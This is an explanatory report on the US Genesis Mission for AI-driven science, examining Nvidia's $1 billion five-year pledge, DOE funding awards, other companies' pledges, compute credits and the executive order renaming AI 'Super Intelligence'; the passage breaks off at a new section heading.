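# Nvidia's $1 billion science pledge and Washington's push for AI-driven research

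## What is the Genesis Mission, and who takes part in it?

The Genesis Mission is a US federal programme to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump created it by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy (DOE) leads it. Universities and government laboratories run most of the funded projects, while technology companies contribute computing power, AI models and staff time. On 8 October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced support for American science that it values at $1 billion over five years. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, counted eleven corporate partners that made new commitments that day, and Nvidia's was the largest.

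### Chips, laboratories and the White House science office

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that does many calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images in video games. Training and running AI models takes the same kind of arithmetic, and so does scientific simulation, since a computer model of the weather or a reactor core largely repeats one calculation across millions of small cells. Nvidia also supplies CUDA, the software platform programmers use to write code for its GPUs.

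"Compute" means computing capacity. Suppliers usually measure it in processor time, so a hundred GPUs running for ten hours provide a thousand GPU-hours. A compute credit is an allowance to use a company's computers or AI models for free, and the company sets its dollar value. A laboratory can use the credit to run a simulation but not to pay a graduate student. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, valued Microsoft's contribution, a typical one, at $60 million, with $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years and $20 million in engineering and support. These are in-kind contributions, which are goods, services or staff time given instead of cash.

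DOE looks after the US nuclear stockpile. It also owns 17 national laboratories, which employ roughly 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff and receive about $20 billion a year, according to *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026). The laboratories house particle accelerators, X-ray sources and supercomputers on a scale that few universities could afford, and outside scientists apply for time on them.

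Michael Kratsios directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House office that coordinates science policy across the government. OSTP has no laboratories and influences research through the president and the budget. Each year, OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget, which assembles the president's spending request, tell agencies what research to favour.

### The executive order

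The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order Trump signed on 24 November, calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The comparison has some historical basis, because the Department of Energy (DOE) and several of its laboratories descend from that programme. It does not extend to funding, because a president cannot appropriate money by order, and everything in this one depends on what Congress provides.

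The order mainly requires the Energy Secretary to set up the American Science and Security Platform, a single secure system. It must include the laboratories' supercomputers, commercial cloud services, the federal government's scientific datasets, and equipment for automated experiments and manufacturing. It must also include foundation models for particular sciences (large AI models trained on broad data, which users then adapt to many tasks) and AI agents (programs that carry out a chain of steps on their own).

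Trump gave the Secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges of national importance, 90 to inventory the available computing, 240 to review the government's robotic laboratories, and 270 to try to demonstrate a first working version of the Platform on at least one challenge. The last deadline passed in August 2026. The inventory had to cover computing "available through industry partners", so companies were part of the plan from the start.

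The administration wants to use this infrastructure to run research as a loop. *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission*, the White House fact sheet that accompanied the order, calls this a "closed-loop AI experimentation platform". "Closed-loop" means that nobody has to carry results from one step to the next by hand. An AI model trained on past results proposes an experiment, such as a recipe for a new compound. A robotic laboratory weighs out the ingredients, heats them and measures what comes out. Whether or not the recipe worked, the model receives the measurement, revises its predictions and proposes the next experiment.

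Small versions already exist. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes inorganic solids this way, and Argonne National Laboratory has a modular robot called Polybot that characterises materials. Kratsios argues that such loops could cut the time from a material's discovery to its use, now around 20 years, by a factor of ten. That looks optimistic as a general rule, since some of those years go into scaling up production and proving that a material is safe, which a laboratory robot does not do. He also acknowledges that instruments from different makers store data in proprietary formats, and that scientists can spend months getting them to exchange data.

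The Mission's best-known goal, to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade", does not appear in the order. It comes from a Department of Energy (DOE) press release issued the same day, *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), which gives no baseline or unit of measurement. Officials have also worded the goal in different ways. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the Mission, spoke at the launch of doubling research productivity, while the White House wrote in July 2026 of doubling the country's research output. These targets differ because output can double simply through doubled spending, with no gain in productivity.

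### How the companies came in

DOE began with its own money, announcing more than $320 million for the first parts of the Platform on 10 December 2025 (*Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, 2025). The largest named pieces are the American Science Cloud, which will store and distribute the laboratories' data and AI models, and a consortium of laboratories that will build scientific models with industry. Another 14 projects deal with robotics and automated laboratories, and 37 awards pay for preparing data and refining models.

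The first company agreements followed eight days later. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists most of the American AI industry as signatories, including Nvidia and its rivals AMD, Intel, Cerebras and Groq, cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle, and the model developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They signed memorandums of understanding, which record an intention to work together and are usually not binding. The department described the signatories as organisations that had expressed interest or already had related projects with the laboratories.

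DOE wrote in that announcement that anything produced for the Genesis Mission will be "architecture-agnostic", meaning it should work on any manufacturer's chips. This commitment matters a good deal for a chipmaker, but the department did not explain how it would ensure it. Code that a scientist writes directly for CUDA must be converted before it runs on a competitor's hardware, so the promise will take effort to keep.

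On 9 February 2026 the Department of Energy (DOE) launched the Genesis Mission Consortium as a permanent organization for the partnerships. The department's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes how the consortium matches members with one another, helps them respond jointly to funding calls and gives them a single point of access to each other's resources. TechWerx, an intermediary that the research institute RTI International operates for DOE, administers the consortium. Members run working groups on AI models, data standards, high-performance computing and cloud infrastructure, and robotics.

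By 22 July the Genesis Mission Consortium included all 17 national laboratories, five nuclear weapons plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Its members had committed more than $800 million in support. This included compute and credits, access to AI models, cloud infrastructure, expertise, research partnerships and direct funding, but the department did not say how much of the total was cash. Membership has since grown to around 70 organisations, according to Gil, whom Wilkinson (2026) interviewed for *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

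This reverses the usual order of federal contracting, because the supplier contributes first. Host (2026), in *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*, described the model as one in which companies contribute in the hope of future revenue.

### The $293 million call and its winners

Researchers apply separately for federal money from the Mission. In February 2026 the Department of Energy (DOE) published a list of 26 challenges, in fields from nuclear energy to quantum computing, and on 17 March it invited teams to apply for a share of $293 million to work on them. *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026) describes two sizes of award. Phase I pays $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, enough to try an idea. Phase II pays $6 million to $15 million over three years, and successful Phase I teams can compete for it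 later. Large teams had to include an industry partner, and DOE encouraged small teams to include one.

The Department of Energy received more than 5,000 applications, according to UT Austin's *Department of Energy's New AI-for-Science 'Genesis Mission' Awards Funding*. On 22 July, it chose 278 of them, or at most about one in eighteen.

Who won depends on what one counts. Wilkinson observed that the teams contain more companies than universities, national laboratories or nonprofits, and the figures in the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) bear this out:

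| | Institutions taking part | Projects led |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 157 | 19 |
| Universities | 142 | 168 |
| National laboratories | 16 | 87 |
| Nonprofits | 13 | 4 |
| Other | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 342 | 278 |

Companies make up 46 per cent of the participants and lead 7 per cent of the projects. The first number also overstates their weight for a simple reason: it counts each institution once, however many teams it has joined, and with only 17 national laboratories in existence the laboratories could never have come out on top. Universities lead six projects in ten. The industry presence is wide, then, but in most teams a company is the partner and an academic or a government scientist is in charge. (These 342 institutions are not the Consortium's membership, though Burt ran the two together.)

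The money is less evenly spread than the projects. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported that DOE had allocated about $250 million in this first round. Nearly a quarter of that goes to Prometheus, a project that applies AI to the design, licensing, construction and operation of nuclear reactors. Prometheus received the only Phase II award in July. Its $60 million over three years is four times the upper limit in the March announcement, and DOE's July release does not explain the difference. Idaho National Laboratory leads the project, and its *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026) reports that the team has 32 partners and has raised more than $200 million in industry cost share, over three times the federal award.

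Nvidia is one of those partners, along with Amazon Web Services and several reactor developers, as NEI Magazine reported. It was involved before the award. In February, Nuclear News' *INL teams with Nvidia in Prometheus project to accelerate nuclear deployment* (2026) covered a partnership between the company and the Idaho laboratory that aims to halve both the time it takes to develop a reactor and the cost of running one. Nvidia was therefore working on the Genesis Mission's largest project months before it pledged the $1 billion.

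The July selections were not yet grants. DOE still had to negotiate terms with each team and reserved the right to withdraw. In October it added 18 more awards, 12 of them Phase II, bringing its own count of first-year projects to 297, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026).

### One project from the inside

A small award shows better than Prometheus what "AI for science" means in daily work. Randall Snurr's team at Northwestern University, with a colleague at Sandia National Laboratories, is looking for materials that can separate lithium's two natural isotopes, lithium-6 and lithium-7, which differ by one neutron. Designers of fusion reactors want lithium-6 because it produces tritium, a fusion fuel, when it absorbs a neutron. They need lithium that is 80 to 90 per cent lithium-6, but natural lithium contains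 less than 10 per cent. The United States stopped producing lithium-6 in 1963 because the process relied on liquid mercury, and has drawn on a shrinking Cold War stockpile ever since, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern researchers selected for Genesis Mission projects* (2026).

The problem is hard because the two isotopes behave almost identically. A useful material has to hold one slightly more tightly than the other, or let one pass through slightly faster. The candidates include zeolites (porous minerals that work as molecular sieves), metal oxides, and chalcogenides (compounds of elements such as sulphur that can form sheets a few atoms thick). There are far too many to make and test one by one.

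The team first runs physics simulations of how lithium atoms sit and move inside a candidate material. Accurate simulations are slow, so the researchers train a machine-learning model to approximate the forces between atoms. They also train other models, called surrogates, to predict the result for a material without a full simulation. The resulting ranking of candidates may be wrong, so chemists then measure some of the materials in the laboratory.

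The team also uses AI to choose which materials to measure. A statistical model known as a Gaussian process predicts how each untested material will perform, with a margin of error. A method called Bayesian optimisation then uses both figures to pick materials that are predicted to perform well, or whose predictions are so uncertain that measuring them would greatly improve the model. Each result improves the next choice. This is the loop that the administration has in mind, but at the scale of a single research group and with researchers still deciding whether to follow the software's suggestions.

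By the end of Phase I, the project team expects to have a first map of which kinds of material favour which isotope, and to show whether its approach works better than conventional modelling or trial and error. The test could show that it doesn't, which is a strength of the design.

Kratsios says today's AI suits problems with a huge number of possible combinations, plenty of structured data and a clear measure of success. His model case is predicting protein shapes, for which decades of laboratory data already existed. Snurr's problem has the combinations and the clear measure of success, but less data, because hardly anyone has explored these materials for this purpose. Much of the nine months will go into producing that data.

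Northwestern lists no company on the lithium team, but the AI company Lila Sciences is part of another Northwestern project, on making the plastic polyethylene from captured carbon. Lila supplies the software that plans across the two linked chemical reactions, Northwestern leads the project, and Argonne contributes laboratory facilities.

### The expansion of July 2026

Until the summer, the Genesis Mission was mostly a DOE effort. On 22 July, at a summit in Washington, Kratsios announced that more than 15 federal agencies would take part, with commitments of over $5 billion. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the agencies' contributions as a mix of research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities, but does not break down the total.

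Usually, another agency supplies data and DOE supplies the computers. DOE's supercomputers will train models to detect disease earlier, using the Department of Veterans Affairs' health records and the genomes from its Million Veteran Program. NASA has more than 150 petabytes of observations from telescopes and spacecraft, and the health department will supply data on childhood cancers. The Department of War and DOE's nuclear weapons agency plan to use AI to shorten the design and testing of weapon components. In one challenge without a partner agency, DOE aims to use AI and factory data to speed up research on new kinds of chip, which is Nvidia's own business.

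DOE first showed the Platform at the same summit, in a pre-recorded video, after several delays. FedScoop described a single sign-on for users from any partner institution, access to the laboratories' datasets and simulation tools, and a "Model Access Gateway" that lets scientists choose a commercial AI model and start work without a purchasing process. The gateway also gives the companies that supply those models a direct way to reach the country's publicly funded researchers.

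Kratsios published *Science: A New Golden Age* the day before the summit. It is OSTP's attempt to replace the 1945 report by Vannevar Bush that shaped American science funding after the war. Kratsios argues that research spending has grown while breakthroughs have slowed, and that too much money goes to established institutions and too little to individual scientists with bold ideas. He also argues that the government should "fully fund and expand" the Genesis Mission.

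Kratsios bases his case for relying on companies on who pays for research now. American business spends around $700 billion a year on research and development, more than three times what government and higher education spend together. He concedes that most of that has historically gone into late-stage product development, so the comparison overstates industry's support for science. His stronger evidence is that business now funds nearly as much basic research as the federal government does. The gap between the private and public sectors is clearest in AI, where the computing clusters that train the most capable models cost billions of dollars and only a handful of companies have the engineers to run them. He concludes that public institutions must learn to "leverage rather than replicate" what the private sector can do, which would make a chipmaker's donation of computing a normal part of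 federal science policy.

### Who decides what

DOE called the Mission "led by the Department of Energy" at its launch, while the White House called it "led by the White House" in July 2026. Both descriptions fit the order. Trump made Energy Secretary Chris Wright responsible for carrying out the Mission within DOE, which means setting priorities there and building and operating the Platform. Wright put Gil in charge of running the Mission, and DOE chooses the winners of its own funding calls. Trump gave "general leadership" to his science adviser, Kratsios, who also directs OSTP. Kratsios coordinates the agencies, issues guidance to them and reviews DOE's list of challenges.

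The other agencies keep their own budgets, data and legal duties, and take part within those limits, but how independent they are in practice is disputed. At a House hearing in July, Democrats asked whether OSTP was overriding award decisions at the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of university research outside medicine. McKenzie (2026) reported in *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up* that Kratsios denied any part in reviewing individual grants, and that Representative George Whitesides replied that his office had information to the contrary, from an unnamed source. The foundation did not answer McKenzie's question about political appointees.

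Congress decides how much federal money the Mission gets. By 23 November 2026, Congress had passed no 2027 appropriations for it, and Gil told Wilkinson that "we are limited by funding".

Companies have no formal say over which projects DOE pays for. Under the order, DOE must vet companies before they use the Platform, hold them to security and export-control rules, and write policies on who owns inventions from joint work, including those from AI-directed experiments. Companies do have a voice in the Consortium's working groups, where members discuss data standards and computing infrastructure, both of which affect whose hardware is convenient to use. The order doesn't require companies to contribute anything, so each one decides what to offer, for how long, and what value to state for it.

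## What did Nvidia promise, and how much is it worth?

On 8 October 2026 Nvidia announced support for American research and development that dpa-AFX's *NVIDIA Commits $1 Bln To Advance U.S. Science Over Five Years* (2026) describes as "commitments valued at $1 billion over the next five years". It made the announcement at Science: A New Golden Age, a White House summit in Washington where its founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, also received the National Medal of Science. Nvidia gave a total, a period and three uses, but left out most of the terms an outsider would need to check the total, so for now the $1 billion is the company's own valuation.

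### The three uses

According to *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* (Constantin, 2026), Nvidia will support university research, fund quantum computing in the United States and back cloud providers that serve government needs. It wants to strengthen quantum computing, healthcare and energy security. Of these three fields, only quantum computing is funded directly, so any money for healthcare and energy security will presumably come through a university or a cloud provider.

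The university part of the pledge probably means computing. In *英伟达拟5年投入10亿美元，推动美国“超级智能”科研，布局量子计算、医疗和能源安全*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 杨 describes it as helping universities and colleges get access to compute and AI infrastructure.

Nvidia could deliver the quantum part as donated equipment or as investments. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1 and so let some calculations finish in far fewer steps. Qubits make errors constantly, so engineers spread each piece of information over many qubits, and an ordinary computer works out from repeated measurements which of them have gone wrong. Nvidia sells GPUs and software for this error correction and for simulating quantum chips before anyone builds them, and it could give these to laboratories. It could also buy shares in quantum companies, as its venture arm did in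 2025 with PsiQuantum and Quantinuum, but Nvidia would then own an asset that may rise in value.

The cloud part is the hardest to picture. A cloud provider buys computers and rents them out over the internet, and most of the AI chips that providers buy come from Nvidia. "Support" for a provider with government customers might mean discounted chips, engineers on loan or money for a new data centre. A scientist at a federal agency would benefit only if the provider passed on some of the support through lower prices or more machines.

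Nvidia also invited scientists to collaborate on research using its compute and its "super intelligence infrastructure" (the administration's preferred name for AI). DOE's spring competition had published rules, whereas Nvidia's offer of a collaboration suggests that the company will choose its partners itself and have some part in the work.

### Nvidia's part in the phase 2 awards

DOE chose a second batch of Genesis Mission projects on the day of the summit, and Nvidia is a collaborator on several of them. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists twelve of the larger Phase II awards. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, put their value at $159 million, an average of about $13 million per project, which is near the top of DOE's range for such awards.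 With the roughly $250 million allocated in July, the awards total more than $400 million, well above the $293 million DOE first offered.

Constantin reported that Nvidia's projects are in quantum computing, fusion, accelerator design and microelectronics. "Accelerator" here probably means the particle accelerators that DOE's laboratories run, though chip engineers also use the word for AI processors.

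These awards are federal money for research teams, so they are separate from the $1 billion, even though Nvidia publicised both together. Nvidia is on the teams partly because DOE requires large ones to include an industry partner.

Industry partners often pay part of a project's cost, as they have promised to do in the Prometheus reactor project. If Nvidia gives computing time or engineers to such a project, it could count the gift towards both the project's industry share and its own $1 billion pledge. Public information doesn't show whether it does this.

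### Commitments, an investment or credits?

Huang's own statement called the sum "a $1 billion investment", which is a stronger claim than "commitments valued at $1 billion". An investment is money spent, usually in the hope of a return, whereas these commitments are promises that Nvidia itself has valued. The two phrases would mean the same thing if Nvidia paid the whole sum in cash. But cash doesn't need valuing, and companies tend to use the longer phrase when part of what they offer is in kind. The more cautious wording is therefore the better guide to what Nvidia has promised.

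Press coverage has blurred the difference. Constantin opened with commitments that Nvidia "values at $1 billion" and wrote in the next sentence that the money would be spread over five years. Wilkinson, under a headline about AI tools and compute credits, wrote that Anthropic and Google were "putting capital towards the consortium". A reader could easily conclude that universities will soon receive $1 billion to spend.

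The White House gave a third description of the sum, counting Nvidia's $1 billion as part of $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits for the Genesis Mission Consortium. University research fits this description well if Nvidia gives universities computing time. Quantum computing fits if laboratories receive software, equipment or time on a machine, but not if Nvidia buys shares in a quantum company. Support for cloud providers fits poorly, because compute credits go to the people who use computing, not the businesses that sell it.

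The two accounts may still be compatible. Other companies run most of the data centres that contain Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia would probably have to rent machines from cloud providers to hand out computing time on a large scale. It might pay a provider to run a laboratory's simulations, and could then describe that payment as both support for the provider and a credit for the scientist. If this guess is right, some of the pledge would be cash, but the cash would go to companies that buy Nvidia's chips.

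The Consortium's role is just as uncertain. It does not appear in Nvidia's three uses, as reported, and a university could get computing from Nvidia without the Consortium's involvement. Wilkinson and the White House treat the full $1 billion as a contribution to the Consortium, which may go beyond what Nvidia promised.

### The other companies' pledges

Eleven companies made pledges at the summit. IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026) gives amounts for the largest five, taken from a White House fact sheet. It names Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the memory chip maker Micron among the other six.

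| Company | Pledge |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1,000 million |
| AMD | $500 million |
| OpenAI | $200 million |
| Anthropic | $150 million |
| Google | $150 million |
| *Largest five together* | *$2,000 million* |
| AWS, Micron and four others | about $400 million |
| **All eleven** | **about $2,400 million** |

The $400 million is the published total minus the five known pledges, and it averages about $67 million for each of the six. *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research* (Constantin, 2026) wrongly attributed the whole $2.4 billion to five companies, but the five amounts it listed add up to only $2 billion.

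Nvidia accounts for about 42 per cent of the $2.4 billion total, and the two GPU makers, Nvidia and AMD, for more than 60 per cent. AMD's pledge is arguably more generous, since it is half the size of Nvidia's and AMD's sales are a small fraction of Nvidia's. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to AI models, so their contributions are probably credits for using those models. If so, a dollar from OpenAI would buy a scientist something quite different from a dollar from AMD, which is one reason to treat the total as a rough indication of size.

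DOE had already announced more than $800 million in partner support in July, before the October pledges. If no company counted the same offer twice, the two rounds total about $3.2 billion.

Some of the July pledges came with more detail. Microsoft listed the credits and engineering support in its $60 million pledge separately. IBM offered up to $50 million in access to its quantum computers over five years, according to GovConWire. Nvidia gave no similar breakdown of its pledge, which is about seventeen times the size of Microsoft's.

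### What makes up the "more than $6 billion"

The company pledges were part of a larger package, which IANS put at more than $6 billion in total. The White House's fact sheet for the day is *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026). The table combines the amounts IANS reported with the two Graham gave for DOE's Phase II awards and its early-career researchers.

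| Initiative | Amount | Who contributes |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools and compute for the Genesis Mission | $2.4 billion | Eleven companies |
| Virtual models of cells and biological systems | $1.8 billion | National Institutes of Health, DOE and Biohub |
| Scientific computing and training in Georgia | $1 billion | Universities, industry and the state |
| X-Labs Consortium, for multidisciplinary teams | more than $310 million | Industry and philanthropy |
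| Competition to build fault-tolerant quantum computers | $215 million | DOE |
| New Phase II awards | $159 million | DOE |
| Scientific instruments and autonomous laboratories | more than $100 million | National Science Foundation and DOE |
| Genesis Mission Fellowship | $100 million | DOE, with industry partners |
| Early-career researchers | $96 million | DOE |
| **Total** | **about $6.2 billion** | |

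The White House may have compiled its list differently. The items from IANS add up to about $5.9 billion, and the two DOE items from Graham bring the total to over $6 billion. Several other announcements had no reported price, including a computing consortium of more than 14 universities in ten states, a nuclear-powered spacecraft planned for a 2028 Mars mission, and a reactor for the Moon.

Most of the $6.2 billion that Trump unveiled is not federal money. Companies and philanthropies alone account for about $2.7 billion. Another $2.8 billion is in the biology and Georgia projects, whose backers include a philanthropic research organisation, universities, companies and a state. IANS does not give each backer's share. Federal agencies' items come to about $670 million, or 11 per cent, including a fellowship in which students will spend time with industry partners.

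The administration also pointed to money it had committed earlier. IANS lists $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, announced in July, and $1.5 billion from the National Science Foundation for independent research laboratories. The new items reach $6 billion without these sums, so the headline figure appears to exclude them. Adding all three would give more than $12.5 billion, but could count some projects twice.

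DOE's Phase II awards are the most likely overlap, because DOE opened the competition in March and the White House's July total already included research awards and funding opportunities. The funding for autonomous laboratories may also overlap. GovConWire reported that the National Science Foundation had committed $380 million to a network of them in July, and the October money may or may not be in addition to that.

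### What Nvidia has left open

Nvidia has not said how it will divide the money among universities, quantum computing and cloud providers, as Constantin noted. The announcement is consistent with an even split, which would give universities about $67 million a year. It is also consistent with cloud providers receiving 80 per cent, which would leave $40 million a year for universities and quantum computing combined.

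The share of the pledge that is cash is also unknown. That share may matter more to a laboratory than the total, because credits can't pay salaries and are of little use to a group that has no one to write the code.

The pledge's worth also depends on the price Nvidia assigns to computing time. Suppose it gave away $200 million of GPU time in a year and valued each GPU-hour at $4. Scientists would receive 50 million hours, or about 5,700 GPUs running day and night. At $2 an hour, they would receive twice as many. (These prices are examples, since Nvidia has published none for the pledge.) For comparison, Nvidia and Oracle plan to put 100,000 GPUs into Solstice, DOE's largest supercomputer for science, at Argonne National Laboratory. Cloud customers who commit to large amounts often negotiate prices well below list price, so a company that values its gift at list price can reach a given dollar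 total with much less computing.

The value also depends on the yearly schedule. Nvidia has said "over five years", which could mean $200 million each year or a small start and a large finish. If the price of an hour on a particular chip falls by 30 per cent a year, that hour costs about a quarter as much in the fifth year as in the first. If Nvidia promises dollars of credit, a scientist who waits until the fifth year gets about four times as many hours. If it promises a number of hours valued at 2026 prices, the scientist gets hours that anyone could then buy for about a quarter of the stated sum. Prices may also rise while computing is scarce, which would reverse the effect.

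The most practical unknown for researchers is who can apply. Nvidia has not publicly said whether any American university may apply or only those it already works with, whether a scientist at a small college has the same chance as one at a large laboratory, or who will judge the proposals. It is also unclear whether recipients may use their credits on other companies' chips. This seems unlikely, but a pledge that runs through cloud providers might allow it, because the large providers rent out several makes of chip.

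No binding contract is publicly known either, and the memorandum of understanding that Nvidia signed with DOE in December 2025 probably isn't one. Nvidia has reasons to keep a promise it made at the White House. But if it delivered only $600 million by 2031, or valued $600 million of services at $1 billion, it isn't obvious that any university would have grounds to claim the difference.

### A credit does not reserve a machine

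A compute credit works much like a gift card. When a university runs a job, the provider calculates the bill at its usual prices and deducts it from the credit. The credit does not guarantee that the provider will have computing capacity available.

The large cloud providers' computing was scarce and expensive in late 2026, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal. The report called it unclear how the companies would reserve any for researchers. Constantin, citing Bloomberg, made the same point and added that the companies sell the same machine time to customers who pay commercial rates. When a provider's data centres are full, it can't sell the hours it gives to scientists, so it has a reason to serve paying customers first unless it has promised otherwise.

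AWS, one of the eleven companies, sells discounts and reservations separately under its standard published terms. A customer who requests a machine on demand gets one only if Amazon has it free in the chosen location, and otherwise receives an insufficient-capacity error. A customer with a Savings Plan gets lower prices by committing to spend a fixed amount per hour for one or three years, but the plan doesn't reserve a machine. With a Capacity Reservation, Amazon holds a given number of machines of a given type in a given location, and the customer pays for them whether or not they are used. For AI work, Amazon also sells Capacity Blocks, which are clusters of GPU machines booked for fixed dates and paid for in advance.

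Nvidia has specified only a dollar amount, which is not a promise of reserved capacity because that would have to specify a type of machine, a quantity, a place and a period.

How much this matters depends on the job. A chemist who can't get one GPU for an afternoon can try again that evening or in another region. A team training a large AI model may need several hundred GPUs at once for weeks, all in one building and joined by a fast network. If the provider can supply only 60 per cent of them, the team may have to redesign or postpone the work. Credits on their own are therefore least reliable for the large projects that the Genesis Mission often advertises.

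The national laboratories avoid the problem because DOE owns the machines. Reviewers award each project a set number of supercomputer hours, and jobs wait in a queue until enough processors are free. Scientists may wait for days, but they compete with other scientists, and commercial customers can't outbid them. Nvidia could offer something similar by reserving part of a large machine for universities, and a five-year pledge gives it time to do so.

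### How large the pledge is for Nvidia

Nvidia can easily afford the $1 billion pledge. Xinhua (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* that the company's latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion and its net income, the profit after all costs and taxes, was $65.3 billion. That is about $53 million in revenue and $30 million in profit for every hour of the 13-week quarter.

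| | Whole pledge ($1 billion) | One year of it ($200 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one quarter's revenue | 0.9% | 0.17% |
| Share of one quarter's net income | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Time Nvidia needs to take it in as revenue | 19 hours | just under 4 hours |
| Time Nvidia needs to earn it as profit | 33 hours | just under 7 hours |

If Nvidia pays in equal yearly instalments, it will give $200 million a year. That is less than a tenth of one per cent of the roughly $261 billion in net income it would earn over four quarters like the latest. The same share of $50,000 in take-home pay is about $38. The sum is significant for the recipients, at about 1 per cent of what all 17 national laboratories receive each year.

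The calculation so far assumes that the pledge costs Nvidia $1 billion, but it could cost much less if the company gives hardware. Suppose Nvidia donated equipment with a list price of $1 billion. The company reported a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products sold, of 73.4 per cent for the quarter that ended in October 2025. At that margin, the equipment would cost about $266 million to make, or $53 million a year. Each percentage point of margin changes the total by $10 million. These figures exclude the cost of designing the chips, which Nvidia would have spent anyway.

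This illustration leaves out lost sales. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, each donated chip is one it could have sold, and the company gives up the full $1 billion of revenue, which economists call the opportunity cost. The lower figure is right only for chips that would otherwise have gone unsold, or that Nvidia's suppliers could make in addition to its normal orders. With demand as strong as it was in late 2026, the true cost of donated hardware would probably be closer to the list price than the production cost suggests.

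The pledge could cost Nvidia anywhere from the full $1 billion to a small part of it, depending on the form the support takes. Cash for a university costs Nvidia the full amount, before any tax relief. Shares in a quantum company might end up costing nothing, or making a profit. A free software licence valued at $10 million may cost almost nothing beyond technical support, because software is cheap to copy. Credits that expire unused cost nothing, although they still count towards the headline total.

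### Delivery up to December 2026

By early December, two months into the five-year pledge, no university, laboratory or cloud provider had been publicly identified as a recipient, and no figure had been published for the money or computing delivered. That is early to expect much, because universities take months to sign contracts and a company would normally have to set up an application process first.

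On 16 November, Nvidia announced work in the fields it had named. It plans to connect its DGX B200 computers, which each contain eight GPUs, with IBM's quantum computers. The two companies will also support a platform at Fermilab, DOE's particle physics laboratory near Chicago, for research on quantum error correction and on uses for future quantum machines. Nvidia also released an algorithm that it says decodes errors up to 13,000 times faster in error-correction research. Speed matters because errors pile up if the ordinary computer that decodes them takes too long.

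On 1 December, at its conference in Washington, Nvidia announced another advance in quantum error correction, which it linked to DOE's targets for quantum computing. It also presented software that simulates the extreme conditions in fusion research, and announced a collaboration on autonomous medical robots with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, a federal funder of medical research.

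These projects closely match the pledge's fields, but Nvidia was working in all of them before October. Nvidia says it had been a partner of the national laboratories for more than two decades. In September, its quantum software had already shortened design work at Fermilab. Nvidia presented the autumn projects as news about its technology and partnerships, and did not describe them as part of the $1 billion. If it later counts such work towards the total, part of the pledge will consist of research the company would have done anyway.

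## Why is it called "super intelligence", and does the national leadership argument hold?

On 29 September 2026, nine days before Nvidia's announcement, Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". The name covers every kind of AI, and the order changed no law. Elsewhere "superintelligence", usually one word, means AI far more capable than any human, and Nvidia has not announced a project to build that. Huang and the White House use the new name while arguing that giving scientists AI will keep the United States ahead of other countries. Good evidence supports parts of that argument, but scientific leadership is less certain to bring industrial leadership than Huang suggests.

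### What the order changed

Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, applies to the executive branch's letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" and "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms where the rule applies, as quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). The order sets no deadline for the switch. The law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. The order does not bind companies, so Nvidia's use of the term is voluntary.

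Trump defined SI as whatever federal law already counts as AI. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* covers any machine-based system that works towards goals set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment. It sets no minimum level of ability, so a spam filter qualifies, as does the statistical model that helps Northwestern's chemists choose which lithium materials to measure.

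This may not last. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to send him draft legislation with a federal definition of SI and any changes to the definition of AI. Only Congress can put such a definition into law. Wiley Rein expects the proposal to affect the statutes that authorise AI research at the National Science Foundation and DOE. A definition limited to the most capable systems might leave out the modest machine-learning models that many Genesis Mission projects use.

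### The older meaning

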